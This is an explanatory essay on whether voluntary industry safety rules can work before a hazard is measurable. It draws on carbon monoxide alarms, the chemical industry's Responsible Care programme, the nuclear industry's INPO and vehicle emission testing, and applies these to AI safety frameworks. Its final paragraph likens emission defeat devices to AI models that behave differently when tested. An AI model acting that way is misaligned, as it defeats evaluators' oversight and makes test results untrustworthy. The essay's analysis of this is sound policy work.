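# Can industry self-regulation work before the hazard can be measured?

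## What is industry self-regulation, and what does it take to measure a hazard?

Industry self-regulation is the practice of companies writing and applying their own safety rules without a legal duty to do so. Companies have made such rules for food, chemicals, advertising, computer security and, since 2023, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The rules usually include a promise about some danger, such as keeping it low or stopping work if it grows. Checking whether a company has kept its promise depends largely on being able to measure the danger.

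*Self-Regulation* (Ogus, 1997) uses the term for everything from private ordering without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. A simple form is one company's policy for itself, such as the AI developer Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework". An industry code is wider, because competitors agree on it, often through a trade association. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has listed codes for businesses as different as British vehicle repairers and New Zealand advertisers. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992) names free riding as an obstacle to such codes, because a firm can benefit from the good reputation a code earns for the whole trade without following it.

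In private certification, a testing body checks a product against a published standard and lets the maker put a label on it. Underwriters Laboratories, a private American testing organisation now known as UL, published a voluntary standard for home carbon monoxide detectors in 1992. *New Standard For Carbon Monoxide Detectors Can Save Hundreds Of Lives* records that, although the standard was voluntary, a federal agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), urged shoppers to look for the label.

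Self-regulation can also have legal backing. American securities firms and advertisers regulate themselves under federal oversight. Sometimes the law goes further and requires each company to write its own safety plan, which some scholars call "enforced self-regulation". *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) treats this as a form of government regulation. That seems right, because a company is free to drop a plan it adopted voluntarily but not an identical one that the law requires.

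### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm. Exposure is how much of it reaches a person, and for how long. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A steel cylinder of carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that fuel gives off when it burns incompletely, is a serious hazard, but in a locked store it causes almost no exposure and so carries little risk. A faulty boiler beside a bedroom may hold far less of the gas at any moment, but it can kill a family because they breathe the gas in.

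People can estimate the risk of a common hazard by counting its victims. For example, CPSC staff estimated that there were 146 accidental deaths from carbon monoxide linked to consumer products in the United States in 2009 (Brookman, 2014, *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Conformance Testing to UL 2034*). When a hazard has not yet caused its worst harm, there is no such count, so people have to measure the hazard itself to estimate the risk.

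### Five steps of measurement

Measurement science, or metrology, is the body of agreed quantities, methods, calibration and error estimates that lets different people measure a thing and get the same answer. For a hazard, the work comes down to five steps:

1. Detect the hazard, so that people can tell its presence from its absence.
2. Define a quantity, with a unit.
3. Measure that quantity repeatably.
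4. Link the quantity to harm.
5. Check that test results hold in real use.

People cannot see, smell or taste carbon monoxide, so they need an instrument to detect it. Laboratories use infrared analysers, and many home alarms contain an electrochemical cell that reacts to the gas.

The usual quantity is the concentration in air, in parts per million by volume (ppm) or milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³). The conversion between these units depends on temperature. In its 2010 guidelines on indoor air, the World Health Organization (WHO) equates 1 ppm with 1.145 mg/m³ at 25 °C but with 1.165 mg/m³ at 20 °C. A useful limit also has to specify a length of time, because a minute at 50 ppm is a very different exposure from a day at 50 ppm.

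Repeatable measurement depends on calibration, which means comparing an instrument with a known reference and adjusting it to match. When Brookman and other CPSC staff tested alarms from American shops, they first set the gas analyser on their test chamber to zero with nitrogen, then adjusted its scale with a standard gas mixture. This let them check the alarms' displays against a reliable reading.

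With the chamber at about 150 ppm, nine alarms of one model showed between 170 and 183 ppm, and nine of another model showed between 115 and 247. Measurement error is the gap between a reading and the true value, and the two models had different kinds. The first model consistently read 13 to 21 percent too high, so one correction to the scale would fix most of the error. No single correction would fix the second model's alarms, because their readings differed by more than 100 ppm. They lacked reliability, which means getting the same result when a test is repeated or done by different people. The UL standard allows a display error of up to 30 percent.

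Reliability also depends on details of method that can look trivial. Brookman found that some alarms failed a test if they had too little fresh air after the previous one, probably because their software models the slow build-up and decay of the gas in blood. The standard set no minimum recovery time, and CPSC staff had to ask UL when timing should start because the text was unclear. As a result, two laboratories could have followed the standard carefully and failed different alarms.

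Validity is a separate matter of whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Even a perfect reading of the air in a kitchen is only a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what people care about, which is the supply of oxygen to the heart and brain.

Toxicologists use blood measurements to relate the carbon monoxide in the air to how much the body absorbs. The gas binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, about 245 times as strongly as oxygen does. Doctors can measure the share of haemoglobin it occupies, known as carboxyhaemoglobin or COHb. At 100 ppm, the air contains about two thousand times as much oxygen as carbon monoxide, yet carbon monoxide occupies 14 percent of the haemoglobin if exposure lasts long enough. A table in the British government's *Carbon monoxide toxicological overview* lists COHb levels of 1.6 percent at 10 ppm and 7.6 percent at 50 ppm.

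WHO set a ceiling of 2 percent COHb, based mainly on laboratory exercise tests in which volunteers with heart disease developed chest pain sooner when their COHb rose above that level. In one test, a rise of 4.5 percentage points cut exercise time by 36 seconds, from a little over eight minutes. WHO then used the Coburn-Forster-Kane equation, which predicts COHb from the concentration in the air and the duration of exposure, to calculate how much a resting adult could breathe without exceeding 2 percent. The resulting limits are 100 mg/m³ (about 87 ppm) for 15 minutes, 35 mg/m³ (about 31 ppm) for one hour and 10 mg/m³ (about 9 ppm) for eight hours. COHb takes much longer than 15 minutes to level off, so the 15-minute limit can be higher than the British table might suggest.

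For 24-hour exposure to carbon monoxide, WHO relied more on studies of large populations and set a guideline value of 7 mg/m³. By 2021 it had lowered this to 4 mg/m³, the value adopted in the German Environment Agency's *Hygienic guide values for carbon monoxide (2021)*.

This is about as good as the link between a quantity and harm gets, but it still has weaknesses. Early experiments reported impaired brain function at COHb levels between 2.5 and about 10 percent, and every attempt to replicate them failed. In actual poisonings, WHO calls the relationship between blood levels and symptoms "extremely poor". Long exposure to low levels of carbon monoxide seems to do damage that lack of oxygen cannot easily explain, so COHb may be the wrong thing to measure. WHO also concedes that a "safe level" is partly a decision about how much harm to accept, which measurement cannot settle.

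The first generation of American carbon monoxide alarms ran into trouble in real use. Bizovi, Leikin and colleagues (1998), in *Night of the Sirens*, studied 777 alarm calls to 17 suburban fire departments near Chicago between July 1994 and January 1995. The median was three calls a day, but there were 128 on 22 December. Of the readings firefighters took in the homes, 30 percent were zero and 41 percent were between 1 and 10 ppm. Some of the zeros may have been real leaks that cleared when someone opened a window. Still, the pattern fits Leer's explanation in *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Activations* that the weather trapped vehicle exhaust near the ground. Chicago's fire department answered about 3,500 alarms in 48 hours that December, and three people went to hospital with possible poisoning.

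From October 1998, UL's standard required an alarm to stay silent through 30 days at 30 ppm of carbon monoxide (UL, 2005). The change made false alarms rarer, but 30 ppm is roughly what WHO allows for a single hour. Over a long exposure, it leads to a COHb of 4.7 percent, more than twice WHO's ceiling. So when an alarm that meets the standard is silent, nobody is likely to collapse soon, but the air may still exceed the health guideline.

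Passing a laboratory test does not guarantee that a carbon monoxide alarm will work in a home. UL placed about 70 alarms in the homes of its staff, retested them over four years and found that the vast majority still performed as the standard required. According to UMEM Educational Pearls, a teaching site for emergency doctors, Ryan and Arnold (2011) found that 40 percent of the household detectors they examined failed to sound at hazardous concentrations. The two results may be compatible, since the failure rate was highest among detectors at least ten years old and UL stopped testing after four years. In *Indoor Carbon Monoxide*, McCann, Close and colleagues (2013) examined 104 alarm incidents in London public housing. Engineers disconnected a defective gas appliance in 36 of them, and in 28 they found a faulty alarm or replaced the alarm. McCann and colleagues also warn that the presence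 of gas in a room does not establish how much of it entered anyone's blood.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules differ in how much of this measurement work they require. They are usually classified into three kinds. The classification comes from the study of government regulation, but a company or trade association can write rules of any of the three kinds for itself.

A means-based rule prescribes a specific device or practice. Washington State, for example, requires a carbon monoxide alarm outside each sleeping area and on every floor. An inspector can enforce that rule by counting alarms, without a gas analyser. But somebody must first detect the hazard, link it to harm and check that the device works in ordinary homes. If that work is poor, perfect compliance may achieve little. In *Compliance with Washington State's requirement for residential carbon monoxide alarms*, Hampson and Holm (2017)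 surveyed employees of a Seattle medical centre. They found that the share with an alarm at home rose from 37 percent in 2008 to 78 percent in 2016, after the law took effect. Yet an earlier national analysis had found accidental deaths falling at similar rates in states with and without such laws. Hampson and Holm suggest that people in the other states may have been buying alarms anyway. The comparison doesn't settle whether the laws prevented deaths, but it shows that a count of alarms can be a poor measure of safety.

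A performance-based rule sets a measured result and leaves open how to reach it. The American workplace limit for carbon monoxide is an average of 50 ppm over eight hours, and an employer may meet it with fans, electric forklifts or anything else that works. This kind of rule needs all five steps. Without a defined quantity and a repeatable way to measure it, neither the employer nor the inspector can tell whether the workplace complies, and without a link to harm the limit is arbitrary. Regulators who agree on how to measure a hazard may still set different limits. WHO's limit for carbon monoxide over the same eight hours is about 9 ppm.

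A management-based rule requires a company to analyse its own risks, plan for them and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer describe how American meat and poultry plants came under such a rule in 1996, largely because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses. Each plant must list its hazards, identify the points in its process where it can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it and record the results. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach makes most sense when a regulator cannot easily measure the result and when companies differ too much for one prescribed device to suit them all.

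That makes management-based rules the obvious candidate for a hazard that nobody can yet measure well, but they still require some measurement. The company has to detect the hazard in order to plan for it, and it needs at least a rough idea of what leads to harm. The meat plants' limits are measurements too, though each plant chooses its own. An inspector can confirm that the plan exists and that staff follow it. It is harder to tell whether the plan makes anyone safer, and Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that "good management" is itself ambiguous. The duty can also be limited to planning, as in a Massachusetts law that requires firms to draw up a plan to use less of their toxic chemicals but does not require them to carry it out.

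### Why the question arises for AI

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable AI models and deal with the dangers it finds. The developer first names a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection, such as being able to give substantial help with making a biological weapon. It then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. One type, the uplift study, compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI help. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards to lower the risk, such as blocking dangerous requests or protecting the model from theft. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found that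 they call for evaluations during training as well as before and after release. A later edition lists twelve developers with such policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first version, in 2023, included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, and that the company substantially changed the policy in February 2026.

In theory this works like a carbon monoxide alarm, which takes a reading, compares it with a threshold and triggers a response. But the alarm relies on a unit, a reference gas and a century of physiology, while Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation has little metrology of any kind. Researchers have to infer a model's abilities from indirect signs, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test answers, and a model's performance can change with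 the context.

Self-regulation of AI may still be useful, because it has several functions and some depend on measurement less than others. A company's rules can tell its staff which precautions to take, set a limit, trigger a halt when a model crosses that limit, or give outsiders something to check and compare. For example, it can be sensible to lock up a dangerous substance before anyone knows the lethal dose, but a promise to stay below that dose can't mean much until someone knows what it is. The question is which of the five steps each function needs, and how many are available when the company makes its promise.

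## Why does self-regulation depend on measurement?

A voluntary safety code improves its members' reputations, but complying with it costs money, so a firm can profit by joining and then doing little. In their 2000 study of American chemical companies, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox describe two ways this can ruin a code.

One problem is free-riding by members who adopt the code only on paper, which economists also call moral hazard. Outsiders can free-ride too. Nash, who has compared the codes of American trade associations, points out that firms can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining it. But a member that breaks the code probably does more damage than an outsider, because the association has vouched for that member.

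The other is adverse selection. Companies with poor records have a lot to gain from a respectable label, so they may be more likely than others to join. After an accident, they can cite their membership as evidence that they followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because firms that would otherwise respond to public pressure in visibly different ways come to look alike. They compare it to the economists' "market for lemons", in which buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, a careful company that earns no more trust than a careless one has a reason to leave the scheme, or to become careless itself.

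Both problems would shrink if people could see which members comply. The association could then expel violators, and customers and insurers could treat them differently. King and Lenox note that the smoke screen works only while outsiders find it very hard to judge how members perform.

### How good does the test have to be?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that skipping a safeguard saves a firm c = 10, in any unit of money. The scheme tests its members and charges a penalty P to every firm the test flags. The test flags a violator with probability s and mistakenly flags a compliant firm with probability f.

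A firm that skips the safeguard expects to pay sP in penalties. A firm that installs it expects to pay c + fP. If the firm cares only about money, it will comply only when

(s − f)P > c.

A high s is not enough, because a test that flags every violator is useless if it also flags every compliant firm. The penalty has to grow as the gap between s and f narrows:

| Test | s | f | Penalty must exceed | Average cost of complying at that penalty |
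|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 12.5 | 11.25 |
| Weak | 0.55 | 0.45 | 100 | 55 |
| Useless | 0.5 | 0.5 | no penalty is enough | – |

With the weak test, a compliant firm pays 10 for the safeguard and an average of 45 in mistaken penalties. A government might be able to impose these costs on a company, but a company can leave a voluntary scheme.

With the same numbers, a weak test can cause adverse selection. Suppose membership is worth 15 to any firm and the penalty is 20. With the good test, membership costs a compliant firm 12 on average and a violator 18, so only compliant firms gain by joining. With the weak test, it costs a compliant firm 19 and a violator 11, so only violators gain.

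Repeating a weak test can help. If the runs are independent, a majority verdict over 101 runs flags about 84 percent of violators and 16 percent of compliant firms, and a penalty of about 15 is enough. But repetition improves only a test's reliability and can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing, because every run makes the same mistake.

The calculation leaves out shame, conscience and learning. Some scholars think these can sustain a code without formal penalties, because executives embarrass their laggard colleagues, new values spread through firms, and members teach each other better methods. Shame works much like a penalty, so it too depends on knowing who the laggards are. Teaching doesn't depend on this, because if a cleaner process also saves money, c is below zero and a firm will adopt it without any test.

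### Responsible Care and the Toxics Release Inventory

The American chemical industry relied on this kind of informal pressure in its safety and environmental programme, Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had collapsed in the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company suffered for the failings of the rest.

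In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no performance levels. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less office paper. The codes were management-based rules, but no inspector checked compliance. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on each other, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any company for breaking the codes.

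Researchers could judge the results only because American law already required plants to report their toxic releases. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly figures from manufacturing plants on more than two hundred chemicals in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant with at least ten full-time employees must report if, in a year, it makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses more than 10,000 pounds. The inventory began before Responsible Care, which gave researchers a baseline, and it covered non-members as well as members, which gave them a comparison group.

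King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. They estimated the typical releases of a plant of a given size for each year and branch of the industry, then scored every plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate.

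Firms that had high releases compared with others in their branch were more likely to be members in 1990, and so were firms in dirtier branches. This fits adverse selection, but large and well-known firms also joined more often, presumably because the industry's bad reputation could hurt them most. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later.

Membership did not seem to make firms cleaner. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction in toxicity-weighted releases rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. Members also fell behind similar firms on the relative score, although this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record. That comparison relied on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their releases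 more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed its members' reductions, but more confident that it had not sped them up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. For each plant whose owner had several, they used the characteristics of the owner's other plants to predict whether the owner was a member. Those characteristics should not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join the programme without directly changing anything at a Dow plant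 in Louisiana.

By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants of non-members. That is about four times the 4 percent annual fall in pollution across the whole sample. The exact size is doubtful, because an earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found increases of 7 to 9 percent in pollution per employee, and only in some models. The researchers also had to assume that a firm that learns to clean up one plant does not use the knowledge at its others. They ran statistical checks on this assumption, but it is awkward for a programme meant to spread good practice. Still, neither team found that membership reduced pollution on average.

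The inventory was a rough measure of harm. King and Lenox compared their toxicity weights with a newer set that the EPA was developing, and the two correlated at only 0.43, so pounds released were weakly linked to harm. Plants also had to report how their output had changed since the previous year, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output had fallen by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Errors like these matter less when comparing thousands of plants over many years than they would when deciding whether to punish one company.

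Measurement alone did not make Responsible Care work. The association had yearly figures for its members' plants but did not make membership depend on them. Measurement was still needed to find out that the programme was not working, and King and Lenox remark that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries.

The trade association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that says his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving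 the programme. If that is right, the inventory eventually helped discipline the industry, but only after outside researchers had spent years analysing it.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities built a scheme with much stronger penalties, and they began it before agreeing on any numerical measure of performance. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their decision to a recognition that one utility's actions affect all the others. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the changes that followed, treats them as a surprising success for self-regulation.

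In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry and described how it worked by then. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry, though peers who joined for a single inspection could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks on site, watched operators in simulators and looked at maintenance, training and safety culture. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5, which meant the plant had to shut down.

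Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also charged lower premiums to sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to convince the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever tried.

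INPO has no legal authority over its members, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) makes clear, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. The two worked together at Peach Bottom, a plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the company's response, so it sent more inspectors and letters. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. In terms of the earlier calculation, P was very large. The repeated visits probably also widened the gap between s and f by reducing the risk of punishing a well-run plant over one bad inspection.

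INPO depended on expert judgement from the start, and numerical indicators came more slowly. *INPO status and evaluation program* reports that INPO's inspectors completed an evaluation of 50 operating stations in December 1981. *INPO and the industry* reports that they were due to have evaluated most operating plants at least four times by the end of 1985. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) reproduces a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, about the indicators. According to Pate, the utilities began work on common indicators in 1980, most were using indicators of their own choosing by 1983, and they agreed on an industry-wide set only by 1985. Even in 1989, Pate wrote that INPO's assessment "relies primarily on site visits by experienced evaluation teams", because indicators could lag behind performance by months or years.

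So INPO did not need an agreed numerical measure to begin. Its inspectors still had to be able to tell a badly run plant from a well-run one, but they could do some of that without an index, for example by noticing if an operator was asleep.

It is harder to establish how well INPO worked. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010) reports figures from James Ellis, then INPO's head. A typical reactor had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s and none by 2010, and workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. These are the industry's own figures, and they are proxies for the risk of a major accident, which is too rare to count. It is also unclear from them how much of the improvement was due to INPO rather than the NRC, which carried out about 6,000 inspections a year. Researchers can't compare members with non-members,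 as they did for Responsible Care, because every nuclear utility belonged to INPO. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same problem for other concentrated industries.

Pate's letter mainly warned about what could happen once people had a number to improve. An emergency shutdown, or scram, often means that something has gone wrong, but it is also a main defence against damage to the reactor core. INPO had reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams, often implying that the plant should have fewer. Pate feared that an operator who knew this might hesitate to shut down a reactor that needed it. He reported several cases since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to do so, though he could not directly attribute the delays to pressure from the NRC. The NRC's staff replied that his examples did not show widespread misuse, but agreed to issue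 clearer guidance.

Expert judgement can miss serious hazards. In July and August 1984, a team of experienced NRC inspectors examined the management of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the plant's feedwater system. GAO reports that the NRC's inspection programme, which concentrated on management controls, had not detected the potential for such extensive failures. The NRC then replaced this kind of inspection with detailed examinations of safety equipment. INPO's evaluations may have the same weakness, because NRC staff described them as similar to the inspections the NRC abandoned, though more comprehensive.

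INPO keeps its reports and grades confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgement. INPO officials told GAO, plausibly, that publication would make utilities defensive and less candid with inspectors. But without publication, the public cannot know whether two teams would give the same plant the same grade. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little rigour and has asked whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

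King and Lenox suspect that INPO succeeded because the NRC could punish uncooperative utilities. They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and know enough to recognise poor performance. INPO's inspectors had many past events to learn from. Utilities had to report events such as shutdowns to the NRC, INPO analysed events from across the industry, and the accident at Three Mile Island had already exposed weaknesses in training and emergency response. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to advise AI industry bodies. Inspectors of AI companies would have a much shorter record of failures to learn from, so they may find it harder to recognise a company heading for a serious accident.

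## What did a standard test change for vehicle and methane emissions?

Nobody can judge a car's emissions by looking at its exhaust, whereas an experienced inspector may recognise a badly run reactor. In the 1940s people in Los Angeles did not know that cars were causing their smog, which stung eyes, damaged crops and cracked tyres. When it first became severe, in July 1943, some took it for a Japanese gas attack. City officials blamed a synthetic rubber plant, which closed for a time, but the smog came back.

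In the early 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, traced the smog to hydrocarbons, such as unburned petrol, reacting in sunlight with nitrogen oxides (NOx), which engines also emit. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide into nitric oxide and an oxygen atom, which joins ordinary oxygen to make ozone. Without hydrocarbons, little ozone builds up, because nitric oxide destroys it while turning back into nitrogen dioxide. When hydrocarbons are present, nitric oxide can turn back into nitrogen dioxide without using up ozone, so the ozone accumulates. Haagen-Smit helped develop a simple test for ozone using bent strips of rubber, which took nearly an hour to crack in clear air but only minutes in heavy smog.

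The Stanford Research Institute, which the oil industry had hired to study the problem, at first attacked his theory. It then towed a sampling trailer behind cars to measure their exhaust. By 1955 it had conceded that exhaust was the largest single source of hydrocarbons in the city's air, according to *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emissions rules.

### Joint research and the charge of delay

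In December 1953 the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the American car makers' trade group, set up a committee to study exhaust. Its members visited Los Angeles a month later and, in the words of two Chrysler engineers, became "believers". In 1955 the companies agreed to exchange technical data and share patents on emission controls without royalties. The federal judge Manuel Real noted in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that the agreement also stopped any company from announcing a control device without the others' consent (Real, 1973).

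As part of the joint work, a panel of the association surveyed Los Angeles traffic and designed a test cycle of 11 driving modes, which are short stretches of idling, accelerating, cruising or slowing down. To find out what ordinary cars emitted, researchers then drove 293 cars along paved sections of the Los Angeles River, putting most of the cars through a version of this cycle. California used the results for its first exhaust standards, which it announced in December 1959. The standards allowed 275 ppm of hydrocarbons and 1.5 percent carbon monoxide, respectively 80 and 60 percent below the state's estimates for cars without controls.

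The industry had therefore contributed much of the test, but it had less reason to hurry with the exhaust-control devices. Under a 1960 law, the limits would not apply until a year after a state board approved at least two devices. In March 1964 the association said its members aimed to meet the limits in their 1967 models. In June the board approved four devices from outside companies, which brought the deadline forward to the 1966 models. By August the four largest car makers had announced that most of their 1966 cars for California would have exhaust controls.

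In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the association and those four companies under antitrust law, accusing them, Time magazine reported, of "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since 1953. The government alleged that the companies could have fitted one cheap device nationwide a year earlier but had agreed to wait. The device feeds gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine to burn. The government also alleged that executives had lied when they said it was technologically impossible to put exhaust controls on all 1966 models.

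Some internal documents support the charge. In a 1964 memo, an official of the association described an objective of "holding the line" on California's exhaust limits until the 1967 models. In 1959 the industry had voluntarily promised to fit the crankcase device to cars sold in California, and American Motors' research director wrote in another memo that the announcement was timed to "possibly slow down any regulatory action". The device did reduce pollution, so the promise also benefited the public.

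The companies denied wrongdoing. They argued that working separately would have led to more failures, and Chrysler said the suit would "inevitably inhibit" joint research that the government had encouraged. A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, as the court noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970). After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled through a consent decree, a court order that both accept, with no trial, finding of fact or admission of guilt. A General Motors lawyer later said the purpose of the settlement was to free the company's experts to "get on with the job".

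The decree, which State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970) reproduces, barred the companies from agreeing to delay devices and from exchanging most confidential research on them, but let them keep sharing methods of testing and measurement. This distinction was sensible because sharing a test makes rivals' products easier to compare, whereas agreeing on a launch date removes their reason to compete. U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed joint research again but kept the ban on agreed delays for another five years.

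States and cities also sued, asking the court to make the companies fit controls to cars already on the road. Judge Real dismissed these claims because antitrust law exists to protect competition and could not provide that remedy. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed on some delay, so his ruling did not settle whether they had.

### From exhaust to grams per mile

In a driving-cycle test, the car's driven wheels turn on rollers that simulate the resistance of the road. The driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, the same for every car, while instruments analyse the exhaust.

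California's early limits applied to the concentration of each pollutant in the exhaust, so an engine that produced twice as much exhaust could emit twice as much pollution and still meet them. In 1968 federal officials therefore restated the limits for 1970 cars as 2.2 grams of hydrocarbons and 23 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. The officials still used a seven-mode cycle that California had adopted in place of the industry's 11 modes, and they needed a better way to measure mass.

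Constant-volume sampling, which they proposed in 1969, provided one. A pump draws in all the exhaust together with enough air to keep the total flow constant. When the engine produces more exhaust, less air enters. A small, steady share of the mixture goes into a bag, and at the end of the drive the bag's concentration represents the whole journey. The result is

grams per mile = concentration in the bag × total volume ÷ distance.

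Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 cubic metres of mixture pass through the pump during a 7.5-mile drive. The bag contains 100 ppm of carbon monoxide, after subtracting what was already in the air. At 20 °C that is 116.5 mg/m³, so the car emitted 23.3 grams, or 3.1 grams per mile.

The new procedure also used a different driving schedule, which officials based on recordings of real city traffic. The same car could therefore get a different score without any change to its engine, and the old limits no longer meant the same thing. *Evolution of Federal Light-Duty Mass Emission Regulations* describes how engineers tested groups of cars to work out new ones:

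| Cars tested | Measurement | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 30 without emission controls | Seven-mode test and constant-volume test from a cold start | Convert older baseline figures and set hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits for 1972–1974 |
| 138 from 1970 | The same two tests | Find the equivalent of the 1970 limits on the new test |
| 90 | Cold-start test and a later version with cold and hot starts | Convert limits to the later version for 1975 |
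| 245 from 1971 | NOx on the cold-start test | Set NOx limits for 1973–1974 and 1976 |

In 1970 Congress ordered a cut in carbon monoxide emissions to a tenth of earlier levels by 1975. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) gives the resulting limit as 3.4 grams per mile. The 1970 limit was 23 grams per mile on the old test, but a car that just met it would have scored about 34 on the new one. Without a conversion between the tests, the new limit would have been 2.3 grams per mile, much stricter than Congress intended. The conversion factors were averages, though, so the change of test could still favour some designs over others.

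### What the test made enforceable

A standard test showed that early exhaust controls often failed in use. In 1966 Los Angeles County reported that more than half of 532 new-model cars with exhaust controls exceeded a state limit for hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide or both. The car makers blamed poor maintenance. The cars also emitted more NOx, an essential ingredient of smog, than earlier cars. California had decided in 1959 that it lacked the data to limit NOx and still had no limit, so a car could comply even if its NOx emissions were higher.

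Enforcement also required careful records. In the early 1970s the EPA tested more than a thousand cars and many failed, but the agency could not use the data in court because its engineers had not properly documented how owners had maintained the cars. The EPA then began inviting manufacturers to inspect each car before the test, when nobody knew whether it would pass, and to watch the test.

This helped when the EPA ordered Chrysler to recall 208,000 cars from 1975 for emitting too much carbon monoxide. Chrysler blamed bad maintenance, but the EPA showed that the design was partly at fault, because turning a carburettor screw a twentieth of a turn too far raised emissions substantially. The courts upheld the order. He and Jin report that the EPA recalled about a third of each year's cars in the first 10 to 15 years of the programme but only 5 to 10 percent in the 1990s. They attribute the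 drop to better technology and better testing.

The limits were law by then, so the improvement is not evidence that voluntary promises work. The test gave the government a number to put in a performance-based rule and evidence that could survive a legal challenge.

### Cars that recognised the test

A fixed test also lets manufacturers design vehicles specifically to pass it. A defeat device is hardware or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls in normal driving but leaves them working in the official test. A car with such a device can produce consistent laboratory results that are a poor measure of its pollution on the road. The same problem arises with AI models that behave differently when tested.

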